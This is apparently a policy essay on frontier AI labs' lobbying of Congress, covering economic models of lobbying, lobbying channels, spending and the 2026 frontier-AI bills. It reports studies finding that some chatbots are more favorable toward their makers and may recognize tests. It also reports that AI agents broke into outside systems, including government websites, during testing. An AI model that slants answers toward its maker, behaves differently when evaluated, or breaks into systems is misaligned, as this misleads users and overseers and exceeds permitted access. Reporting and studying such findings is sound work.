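In the model, a policymaker must choose between a reform and the status quo without knowing which is better. The lobby wants the reform either way. It first decides whether to pay for evidence, and then the policymaker decides whether to investigate further. The lobby can then contribute to the cost of passing the reform before the policymaker makes a final choice. The policymaker chooses the reform if the probability that it is right is at least:

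1/2 + c/(2α)

Here c is the cost of passing the reform and α is how much the policymaker gains from making the right choice. If the right choice is worth 10 and passing the reform costs 2, the policymaker has to be at least 60 percent sure that the reform is right before passing it. If someone else covers the whole cost, 50 percent is enough. A subsidy can therefore lead a policymaker to act on weaker evidence without changing their view of that evidence.

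Suppose a policymaker has the resources to investigate a reform or to pass it, but not both. Ellis and Groll find that this policymaker will investigate in more situations than one with plenty of resources would, knowing that if the evidence favors the reform, the lobby will supply the resources still needed to pass it.

Ellis and Groll also expect lobbies to help some people who are not allies. If good evidence could win over a skeptic, the lobby may supply the evidence or pay for the skeptic's own investigation. A researcher who looked only at the final vote could mistake that skeptic for a longstanding ally. If the lobby paid for the investigation, the skeptic's change of position might also look like the result of a bribe, even though new evidence caused it.

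When a policymaker already leans toward the reform, the lobby may prefer that no one investigate further. It can spend its budget on expensive research that reveals little, leaving no money for research that might change the policymaker's mind. This model is less reassuring than Hall and Deardorff's, in which a lobbyist has every reason to give an ally the best information available.

The model has only one lobby and one policymaker, so no rival group can fund the missing investigation. Ellis and Groll also assume that one policy is in the public interest and that any policymaker who knew which one it was would choose it, other things being equal. This assumption fits a factual question, such as whether a safety test works, better than a question of values, such as whether privacy matters more than economic growth.

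### True information that distorts the agenda

Even accurate information can leave the public worse off if it draws a politician away from a more important problem. *Informational lobbying and agenda distortion* (Cotton and Dellis, 2015) shows this with a model in which nobody lies, hides evidence or makes campaign contributions, and the politician wants the same policies as the public.

In the model's example, a politician faces two issues and has time to pass only one reform. The right policy is worth 3 to the public on the first issue and 1 on the second. Each proposed reform has a 40 percent chance of being better than the status quo. The politician can find out whether a reform is better, but loses 1 by investigating it. Each issue also has an interest group, which gains 1 if its reform passes and loses 1/3 if it investigates that reform.

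Without lobbying, the politician investigates the first issue and always gets it right. The politician leaves the second issue alone, which is correct 60 percent of the time. On average the public gets 3 + 0.6 = 3.6.

With lobbying, the group behind the less important reform pays to investigate it. If the evidence is unfavorable, the politician turns to the first issue as before. But 40 percent of the time the evidence is favorable, and the politician has a reform that is certain to help. Investigating the first issue would still cost 1, and passing a reform there would mean giving up this one. So the politician passes the second reform without investigating the first issue. The public's average falls to 3 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) + 1 = 3.52.

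The other group could prevent this by paying for its own investigation, but it would gain only 0.4 − 0.33, or about 0.07, on average. It gains more, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, by waiting and hoping its rival's evidence is bad.

The loss in this example is only about 2 percent, and Cotton and Dellis chose the numbers to show that harm is possible. The loss also depends on the politician being able to investigate the important issue without help. In the version of the model where the issues differ only in importance, lobbying cannot make the public worse off if the politician would otherwise have investigated neither issue. An office with too few staff to study any AI risk on its own therefore has less to lose from a company's evidence than one that would have studied a more serious risk first.

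In Hall and Deardorff's model, the lobbyist's help changes how much work an existing ally does. In Cotton and Dellis's example, the politician learns something true about one issue and stops working on another, even though they still think the second issue is just as important. A lawmaker can therefore give a risk more or less priority because their beliefs about an unrelated problem changed.

### Allies as messengers

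Researchers who see lobbying as persuasion have also found better explanations for why lobbyists approach legislators who already agree with them. *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) argues that when access to legislators is costly, groups give information to allies, who use it to persuade less sympathetic colleagues. *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators* (Awad 2020) finds that allies who are too close to a group will readily endorse its position but cannot convince a majority of their peers.

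*Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure* (Awad and Minaudier, 2022) models a lobbyist who needs time to gather evidence while legislators decide whether to wait for it. The lobbyist shares the evidence privately with one legislator, who then makes a public recommendation. Under time pressure, the legislator in the middle will wait only if the recommendation will be useful enough, so the lobbyist has to choose someone closer to the middle. If the pressure is strong enough, the lobbyist shares the evidence with everyone instead. Awad and Minaudier note in a summary of their work that a legislature's ability to gather its own information can create the same pressure. More in-house expertise might therefore change which members lobbyists choose to brief.

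Both theories predict that lobbyists will mostly meet their allies, so a record of meetings cannot show which one is right. The subsidy theory predicts that the ally will then do more work, while the messenger theory predicts that the ally's colleagues will change their minds. Both can happen together, as when a lab helps a committee member write a speech that persuades others on the committee. It is also unclear what spending totals reveal about a group's strategy or about which policymakers share its views, as Awad and Minaudier (2026) point out in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*.

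Lobbying can also bring benefits later. Awad, Judd and Riquelme (2025), in *Learning by lobbying*, describe today's contacts as an investment in lobbying more efficiently in future. A lab might therefore gain from helping with a bill that has little chance of passing.

### Framing and the limits of a shared goal

Hall and Deardorff's distinction between a legislator's effort and preferences is hardest to maintain when a lobbyist helps frame an issue. A member could present the same reporting bill as consumer protection, as national security or as a paperwork burden on startups. A lobbyist who writes the member's speech saves the office several hours and also chooses one of these frames. After giving the speech a few times, the member may well come to see the bill that way.

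Hall and Deardorff call this view of lobbying promising but set it aside. They say its supporters have not explained why a frame would last when opponents can offer another. That objection is fair on an issue like the clean air rule, which has organized lobbyists on both sides, but it is weaker when only one side has the time or knowledge to brief the office.

They also acknowledge that an ally may share a lobbyist's broad goal but disagree about how to reach it. A member and a lab might both want safety testing, while the lab would prefer a narrower definition of which models the law covers. When the lab advises on that definition, it is no longer helping an ally, and it has a reason to slant its advice. The member may not notice, because they have good grounds to trust the lab on everything else.

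Such changes in preference would be hard to detect from how hard a member works on a bill. In the worked example, a one-for-one match raised the hours on the reporting bill from 20 to 40. A lobbyist who gave no practical help but persuaded the member to raise the bill's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would also get 40 hours. Persuasion would cut the hours on other issues from 80 to 60, but a match can also reduce them if the elasticity is above 1. To find out whether the member's view of the risk had changed, someone would have to ask about it before and after the briefing.

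## What frontier labs give lawmakers, and through which channels

Frontier labs reach lawmakers through private meetings, hearings, trade associations and, more recently, the chatbots that congressional staff use at work. Because hearings leave transcripts and private dinners may leave no record, researchers know most about the formal channels, which may not be the most influential.

### Briefings, hearings and roundtables

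In a private briefing, lab employees explain to a lawmaker or an aide how a model works, what the lab's tests found, or what a bill would mean for the company. They may bring slides or a short paper and may demonstrate the model. A demonstration can teach an aide a lot in a few minutes, but an aide who sees only tasks the lab picked will not learn where the model fails.

Companies have to disclose which institutions they lobbied and on what topics, but not which lawmakers they met or what they said. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

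Lobbyists often call this work education. Craig Albright is the top lobbyist at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*, he said that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". Before the November 2024 election, he called such work "the primary thing that we do" in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. In the same article, Varun Krovi, who lobbied for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that offering to answer technical questions builds trust because the lobbyist is not asking for a vote. But lobbyists can also use education to argue for a policy position. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said AI lobbyists' constant theme was that Congress should not copy the European Union's AI law.

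At a hearing, a lab submits a prepared statement and answers questions it did not choose, on the public record. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared before a Senate committee alongside executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. All four companies sell AI or the equipment and computing power it depends on.

Roundtables are less formal and let members talk at greater length. In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee brought together AI executives, academics and policy experts, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Dave Min. Rep. Eric Burlison of Missouri asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI firms. Rep. Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction".

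### Bill text and policy frameworks

A company can also send a legislator proposed wording for a bill. This saves the office more work than a briefing does, but the public rarely sees the company's role because the wording appears under the sponsor's name. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) that Meta worked behind the scenes to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act in the Senate. The clause would have given the industry immunity from legal claims about child safety and privacy. Meta's lobbying disclosures list online child safety as a topic, which isn't enough to reveal such a clause. Outsiders usually learn about such wording only if someone in the negotiations tells them.

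Labs publish their broader policy proposals and voluntary rules. One think tank executive told Wei and colleagues in early 2024 that announcements such as Anthropic's safety policy and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested a commercial motive, since a large company avoids new costs if a law only requires what it already does, while its competitors have to catch up.

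A more recent agreement could have a similar effect. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord on frontier model safety with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month. Nothing shows that the accord caused this, but it gave senators who preferred voluntary measures an example to cite.

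### Dinners, trips and trade associations

Three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned salon dinners and other social events. One described dinners "where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition". Guests may leave without any documents, but they have met people they can call later. Some officials also enjoy spending time with "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it. Interviewees identified this kind of status as an important source of influence in seven of the 17 interviews.

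Lab visits offer more substance, because lawmakers can question researchers as well as lobbyists. The San Francisco trips that Samuel Hammond's think tank co-sponsors are a 2026 example. Members and their staff must report privately funded trips, but there is usually no public record of a dinner.

Trade associations give lawmakers briefings and draft text on behalf of many companies at once. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centers in 2025, according to *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. The coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). Its filings do not show what each member wanted.

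Lobbying through a trade association can help a company that wants to sound more cooperative than the association does. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and other interviewees said the largest members had the most control over an association's position. One researcher considered the appearance of an industry consensus the most powerful channel, because governments tend to defer to it.

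### Chatbots in legislative offices

Labs also supply chatbots to legislatures, sometimes at nominal prices. In August 2025, the federal government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 per agency for up to a year. The offer included technical support and covered members of Congress, subject to approval. The following month, House administrators were reviewing such $1 deals, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025).

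It is unclear whether any congressional office took Anthropic's offer. President Trump had barred the company from all government business by early March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Senate's Wyden Pledges Battle Over Pentagon Ban on Anthropic*, 2026). But House staff could still use Claude for official work that August, according to a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, 2026).

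Each Senate employee can have a free license for either ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, plus Microsoft's Copilot, according to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* (2026). The Senate itself may pay for these licenses. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half were in use by August 2026. Microsoft also runs the House's training, as Wilson (2026) told House appropriators in written testimony.

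Staff use these tools for much of the work that lobbyists offer to do. One Republican aide told the Post that he used Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. The subcommittee he works for had also used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write members' questions. In South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, state senator Amber Hulse uses AI to research policy and write legislation. House rules bar staff from letting a chatbot finalize a bill, but nobody the Post asked knew of anyone being formally disciplined for breaking the AI rules.

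In Hall and Deardorff's terms, a cheap chatbot resembles a simple grant because it helps any office with any task, while a lobbyist helps allies with one issue. Rep. Cleo Fields's press secretary saves three or four hours a week with AI and can spend them on work unrelated to Anthropic's interests. A lab therefore gains little influence over AI policy from the time its chatbot saves, unless the chatbot's answers favor the lab.

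Staff seem to take AI answers seriously. The research firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 senior staffers in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, and 27 percent said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025. The figure, which Axios published, is not specific to Congress or to AI policy.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether chatbots are less critical of the companies that made them. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for comments using 25 different prompts. Other models graded how favorable each answer was. After adjusting for how bad each story was and how favorable each model was in general, Finke and Casper checked whether models' answers were more favorable when the story was about their own maker.

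Finke and Casper measured models' bias toward their own makers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means entirely favorable answers about the model's maker and entirely unfavorable answers about everyone else. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. All four results were highly statistically significant. They found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

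One prompt was a question about whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. For OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model's answer was no, with a warning against "competitive panic". Finke and Casper chose that answer as an especially partial example, so it is not typical. At each of the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest model was the least partial. Better training could explain this, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

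Another study, *Value Leakage* (2026), found no favoritism among OpenAI's and Google's models on a different question, how likely language models were to lead to artificial general intelligence. The models read a post with different companies' names attached. Two OpenAI models gave the same estimate when the post had OpenAI's name on it, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9 percent lower when it had Google's.

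Neither study involved congressional staff or tested general questions about AI policy, such as whether Congress should require safety tests. The biases that Finke and Casper found are too small for a user to notice in one conversation. An aide who asked Claude for questions to put to Anthropic's chief executive would probably never know if it had left out an awkward one.

### How much the companies spend

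OpenAI and Anthropic have quickly increased their lobbying, but they still spend less on it than the largest technology companies. The table shows federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Its figures come from Axios, except the second-quarter figures for Anthropic and Nvidia, which come from Issue One.

| Company | January–March | April–June | Topics disclosed include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, military procurement |
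| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | Online child safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million | Online child safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Nvidia | – | $1.25 million | Export controls |

Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Totals vary with the counting method. Issue One, for instance, puts second-quarter spending by Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $5.3 million.

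*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second. POGO appears to count more spending than Issue One does, since its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter and Issue One's add up to $4.4 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

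Lobbying spending is a poor measure of how much help lawmakers received because it also covers work aimed at the White House and federal agencies. Much of Anthropic's increase came during disputes with the administration. In the first quarter, the company was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline. Congress may now get more attention, since lobbyists said in March 2026 that they would focus more on Capitol Hill after the administration released its AI framework, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

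Tanglis and O'Grady searched federal disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, and found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on those subjects in 2025. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Because one lobbyist can work for several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 6,110 pairings, and the rest involved unions, universities, advocacy groups and other noncorporate clients.

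The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all kinds, had 91 AI lobbyists, more than any other organization. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Google 45 and Nvidia 28. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 30 biggest employers of AI lobbyists. Many of the other employers were in industries such as health care, finance and defense, so most AI lobbying does not consist of frontier labs explaining their models. The lobbyists in these counts also work on other subjects, and some may have mentioned AI only once.

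Election spending is a different mechanism and involves far more money. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### What counts as lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers paid communication with members of Congress, their staff and senior executive officials about legislation, regulations and other government policy. It also covers research and preparation for those contacts. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one such contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that employer or client on lobbying over a three-month period.

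The act's definition of a lobbying contact excludes committee testimony, reports released to the public, and written answers to an aide's request for specific information. A tutorial on how language models work may also fall outside the act if nobody discusses a bill or policy, but it could make an aide more receptive when the lab later calls about a bill.

Suppose a lab researcher flies to Washington every three months to brief committee staff on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The briefing might shape a bill, but the lab's filing would not list the researcher as a lobbyist, because they would spend far less than 20 percent of their time on lobbying. The filing would list a full-time lobbyist who spent the same afternoon arguing about a tax credit.

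Even a complete filing gives little detail. A company reports its total spending, the topics, and the chambers and agencies it contacted. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that their search would miss cases where a company writes "energy infrastructure" when it means data centers. The European Commission records senior officials' meetings, which allows a more direct count. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that 77 percent of those officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But most of their interviewees doubted that transparency alone would sufficiently limit industry influence.

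### What labs publish and what they withhold

Wei and colleagues asked their experts in early 2024 which channels of influence mattered most. The experts identified agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy (which includes private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4. These counts reflect what informed outsiders noticed and don't measure how well each channel worked. The industry's lobbying and election spending have also grown a great deal since then.

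In nine interviews, experts identified information management, in which companies choose what to disclose or withhold to shape what policymakers know. One expert noted that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Another complained that companies claimed not to know how their data suppliers treated workers. Companies can also answer official questions slowly or incompletely, or publicize their most responsible projects so that new rules seem less necessary.

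An aide can learn something from a lab's refusal to share test results, but only if people outside the lab know that the test was run. Otherwise, the lab can withhold the results without having to refuse a request.

Labs do publish some unwelcome facts. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could get past traditional cybersecurity, and restricted it to selected customers. Many members at the April roundtable were openly worried about such disclosures. The warning also advertised the model's capabilities, but it was more credible because Anthropic gave up potential sales by restricting access.

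That September, as Lau and colleagues reported, several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during testing, including government websites. Self-promotion is a less likely explanation for these disclosures. The companies may have expected the break-ins to become public anyway, but lawmakers still learned about failures they would have struggled to discover themselves.

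### The case for accepting the help

Outside experts have found it hard to keep up with the labs. Asu Ozdaglar, head of MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, told ABC News in 2024 that academics needed access to the computing resources that industry had. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, compared competing with the industry's lobbyists to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. MIT and several nonprofits were also briefing lawmakers, but if Congress had refused to meet companies, it would have lost its best source of information on the newest models.

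Companies also have some reason to give good advice, since a badly drafted rule can be expensive to follow. They don't all want the same thing, and POGO notes that some favor more oversight. A lawmaker who hears from two labs that disagree can ask each what is wrong with the other's proposal. This works less well where the labs' interests coincide, such as on how much they should have to reveal about their training data.

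Accurate technical advice can still narrow a debate. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. For example, an aide might spend a week with a lab's engineers working out how much computing power should bring a model under a safety law. The engineers could answer every question honestly, and the aide might never ask whether computing power is the right test.

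## Which AI risks the subsidy favors: predictions and the record

A lab that offers help with one AI risk makes that risk easier for lawmakers to work on. If such help has much effect, we would expect Congress to be doing more about the risks labs help with than about others that its members consider just as serious.

### Four predictions

Hall and Deardorff wrote in 2006, before today's frontier labs existed, and they made no predictions about AI. These four are inferences from their model and from outsiders' lack of access to labs' internal evidence:

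1. A risk with a well-funded specialist whose aims match a legislator's gets more effort than an equally serious risk without one.
2. Legislators draft remedies that a lab can live with (disclosure, testing, export controls) before remedies that would cost it a lot (liability, licensing, limits on capability growth).
3. Labs with different commercial interests help with different risks.
4. Risks that appear only in a lab's internal data come to lawmakers' attention when the lab chooses to disclose them.

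A matching grant can lead an office to do less work on a risk that it still takes seriously. Suppose a member considers biological weapons and biased hiring software equally important, and would spend 20 of the office's 100 hours on each. A lobbyist then matches every hour the office spends on biological weapons, and nobody offers help on hiring software. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, biological weapons get 40 hours of work, counting the lobbyist's, and hiring software still gets 20. With an elasticity of 2, biological weapons get 66.7 hours and hiring software gets 16.7, a ratio of four to one, even though the member still considers the two risks equally important.

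The prediction about remedies follows from the idea that lobbyists help their allies. A member who wants labs to publish their safety plans can ask a lab's staff to help with the definitions. If the same member wants injured people to be able to sue the lab, its staff have no reason to help, so the member's office must do the work itself or find another specialist. The lab may also help other members who want to delay the liability bill.

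Companies' interests differ most obviously on chip export controls, which hurt companies that sell chips to China but may benefit labs that compete with Chinese developers. The prediction about disclosure is based less on Hall and Deardorff than on the problem of access.

### Two charges against the labs

Critics of the labs make two charges that are hard to reconcile. One is that labs promote concern about catastrophic risk to divert attention from present harms. In this view, a senator who worries about rogue superintelligence will spend less time on discrimination, energy use or the unpaid use of artists' work, which are happening now and would be expensive for the companies to fix. Some critics add that labs want complicated safety rules because smaller rivals would struggle to follow them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarizes a related argument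 by Yew and Judge (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies.

The other charge is that labs stress competition with China to avoid rules. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. She argues that this belief makes criticism harder, because people who want stricter rules can seem to oppose innovation, or even America.

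If labs are using catastrophic risk to divert attention from present harms, their testimony should focus on catastrophes, and bills about present harms should stall while bills about catastrophes multiply. If labs want to burden rivals, the rules they support should fall hardest on smaller developers. If companies bring up China to avoid rules, their references to it should come mostly when they oppose a rule, and the lawmakers who repeat the argument should favor weaker rules.

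### Who testified, and what senators repeated

Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators also expressed: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI serves American values.

Catastrophic risk came up but is not one of the three. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and the subcommittee's chair, Sen. Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be a couple of years away. But in Leach's account, promised benefits did more than feared disasters to draw attention away from present harms. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing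 cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

It is harder to show that senators got these ideas from the companies. Leach quotes both Sen. Cory Booker and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, as saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third. Sen. Chris Coons also brought up the Chinese Communist Party's values at the first hearing, before Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, warned at the fifth against copying China's style of regulation. Senators could have picked up such ideas in private meetings with companies, but the ideas were also common in the press.

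Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider rules that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power, which seems too strong. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models, and in September Blumenthal and Sen. Josh Hawley included licensing in their framework for a bill. Some critics took Altman's proposal as evidence that he wanted to burden rivals, since a large company can get a license more easily than a small one. But Altman also told the senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies and open-source developers. Leach doubts such appeals, because large companies often invoke small business to advance their own interests. Testimony alone is not enough to tell which reading of Altman's motives is right.

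Her paper also contains a count of witnesses by affiliation, though its figures disagree. The main text gives industry ten of 16 participants, while the appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix's categories give these totals:

| Affiliation | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or research | 3 |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 |
| Other academics | 4 |
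| Media companies and their trade groups | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

The industry's share is therefore 38 percent on the narrowest definition and 62 percent on the widest. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei ran frontier labs, though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also testified. Leach classifies none of the witnesses as a current representative of civil society. One of the academics, David Evan Harris, also advised a California initiative on technology and democracy.

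Two of the six hearings were about present problems, namely election deepfakes and AI's effect on journalism. No technology company testified at the journalism hearing, where three of the four witnesses represented media companies. Catastrophic risk does not seem to have distracted this subcommittee from such problems. But it is only one subcommittee, with a Democratic chair, and no comparable count appears to exist for Congress as a whole.

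### What the news coverage adds

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues list 27 mechanisms by which companies can capture regulation, including private meetings, political contributions and sponsorship of research. They coded 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters and covered AI policy around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI law, between October 2023 and March 2025. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had built by sharing articles with each other.

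The study also recorded arguments used to justify capture, which appeared in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest came third, including warnings about falling behind other countries and talk of an "AI race". None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause a catastrophe.

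This fits the charge about China better than the charge about diversion. However, Birhane and colleagues searched for justifications of weak oversight, so they might not have counted a lab's warning about catastrophe. Their closest mechanism is "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety but does little about it.

Birhane and colleagues' numbers depend heavily on which articles they chose. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from their own collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. The coding also took a lot of judgment. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more loosely than Wei and colleagues do, and don't claim that the mechanisms changed any law.

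Concern about foreign competition was prominent in US debates on AI before ChatGPT. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, the policy scholar Daniel Schiff (2022) studied federal AI policy documents and what policymakers, the media and the public said about AI. He found that ethical questions got a good deal of attention, but policymakers partly absorbed them into worries about innovation and geopolitical competition. Today's labs did not start this habit, though they may have encouraged it.

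Lawmakers also use competition with China as a reason to regulate, most clearly in the case of export controls on chips. In early December 2026, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had been reaching China, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). When Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, co-sponsored a bill to regulate frontier models, she said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

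Talk of competition may still affect what kind of rules lawmakers write. In the same press release, Rep. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts defended a single national standard as a way to protect people "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Such a standard would override state laws, as many AI companies want. But the argument has limits, since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

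### Remedies in the federal bills

Congress considered several bills on frontier models in 2026, and their remedies became steadily more burdensome for labs. Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have made large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, submit to outside audits and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The Future of Privacy Forum found that these provisions closely matched existing and pending state laws. A safety group said the plan did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

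The June draft had much in common with what OpenAI was asking for. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology says the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework are evaluations of severe risks, transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" for government purchases. It objects that all of these depend on methods and documents that do not exist yet. This makes them easier for a lab to accept, since the lab has to do little to meet a testing requirement until someone defines the test.

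Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the frontier model provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Department could suspend it for 45 days after a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days after a full written finding. The developer could then challenge the order.

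Anthropic offered Congress a different way to block dangerous models. In October, Politico reported that the company had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. This is a rare documented case of a frontier lab supplying a finished bill, and it became public through a leak. The draft uses nearly the same thresholds as FRONTIER, more than 50 people or $1 billion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). But before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

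Hashim criticizes the draft but considers it better than FRONTIER on labs' security and the risks of automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After safety advocates complained, the company's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

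The draft is the best evidence for the prediction about remedies, at least for the kind of help labs offer. Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies do and put substantial work into drafting a law on the subject, but its draft would have made it harder for the government to stop a release than FRONTIER would. Self-protection is a plausible motive, given the company's disputes with the Trump administration, but Anthropic may also have thought that courts would make fairer decisions than political appointees.

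Lawmakers then moved in the other direction, and by December 4 they had put forward three stronger proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

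| Proposal (2026) | Main remedies | Stronger state laws on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Published safety plans, incident reports, audits | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar disclosures and audits, plus emergency orders to suspend a model | Overridden, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Outside evaluations, and a court order to block a model | Overridden |
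| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testers inside labs, binding standards, liability, limits on capability growth | Kept |

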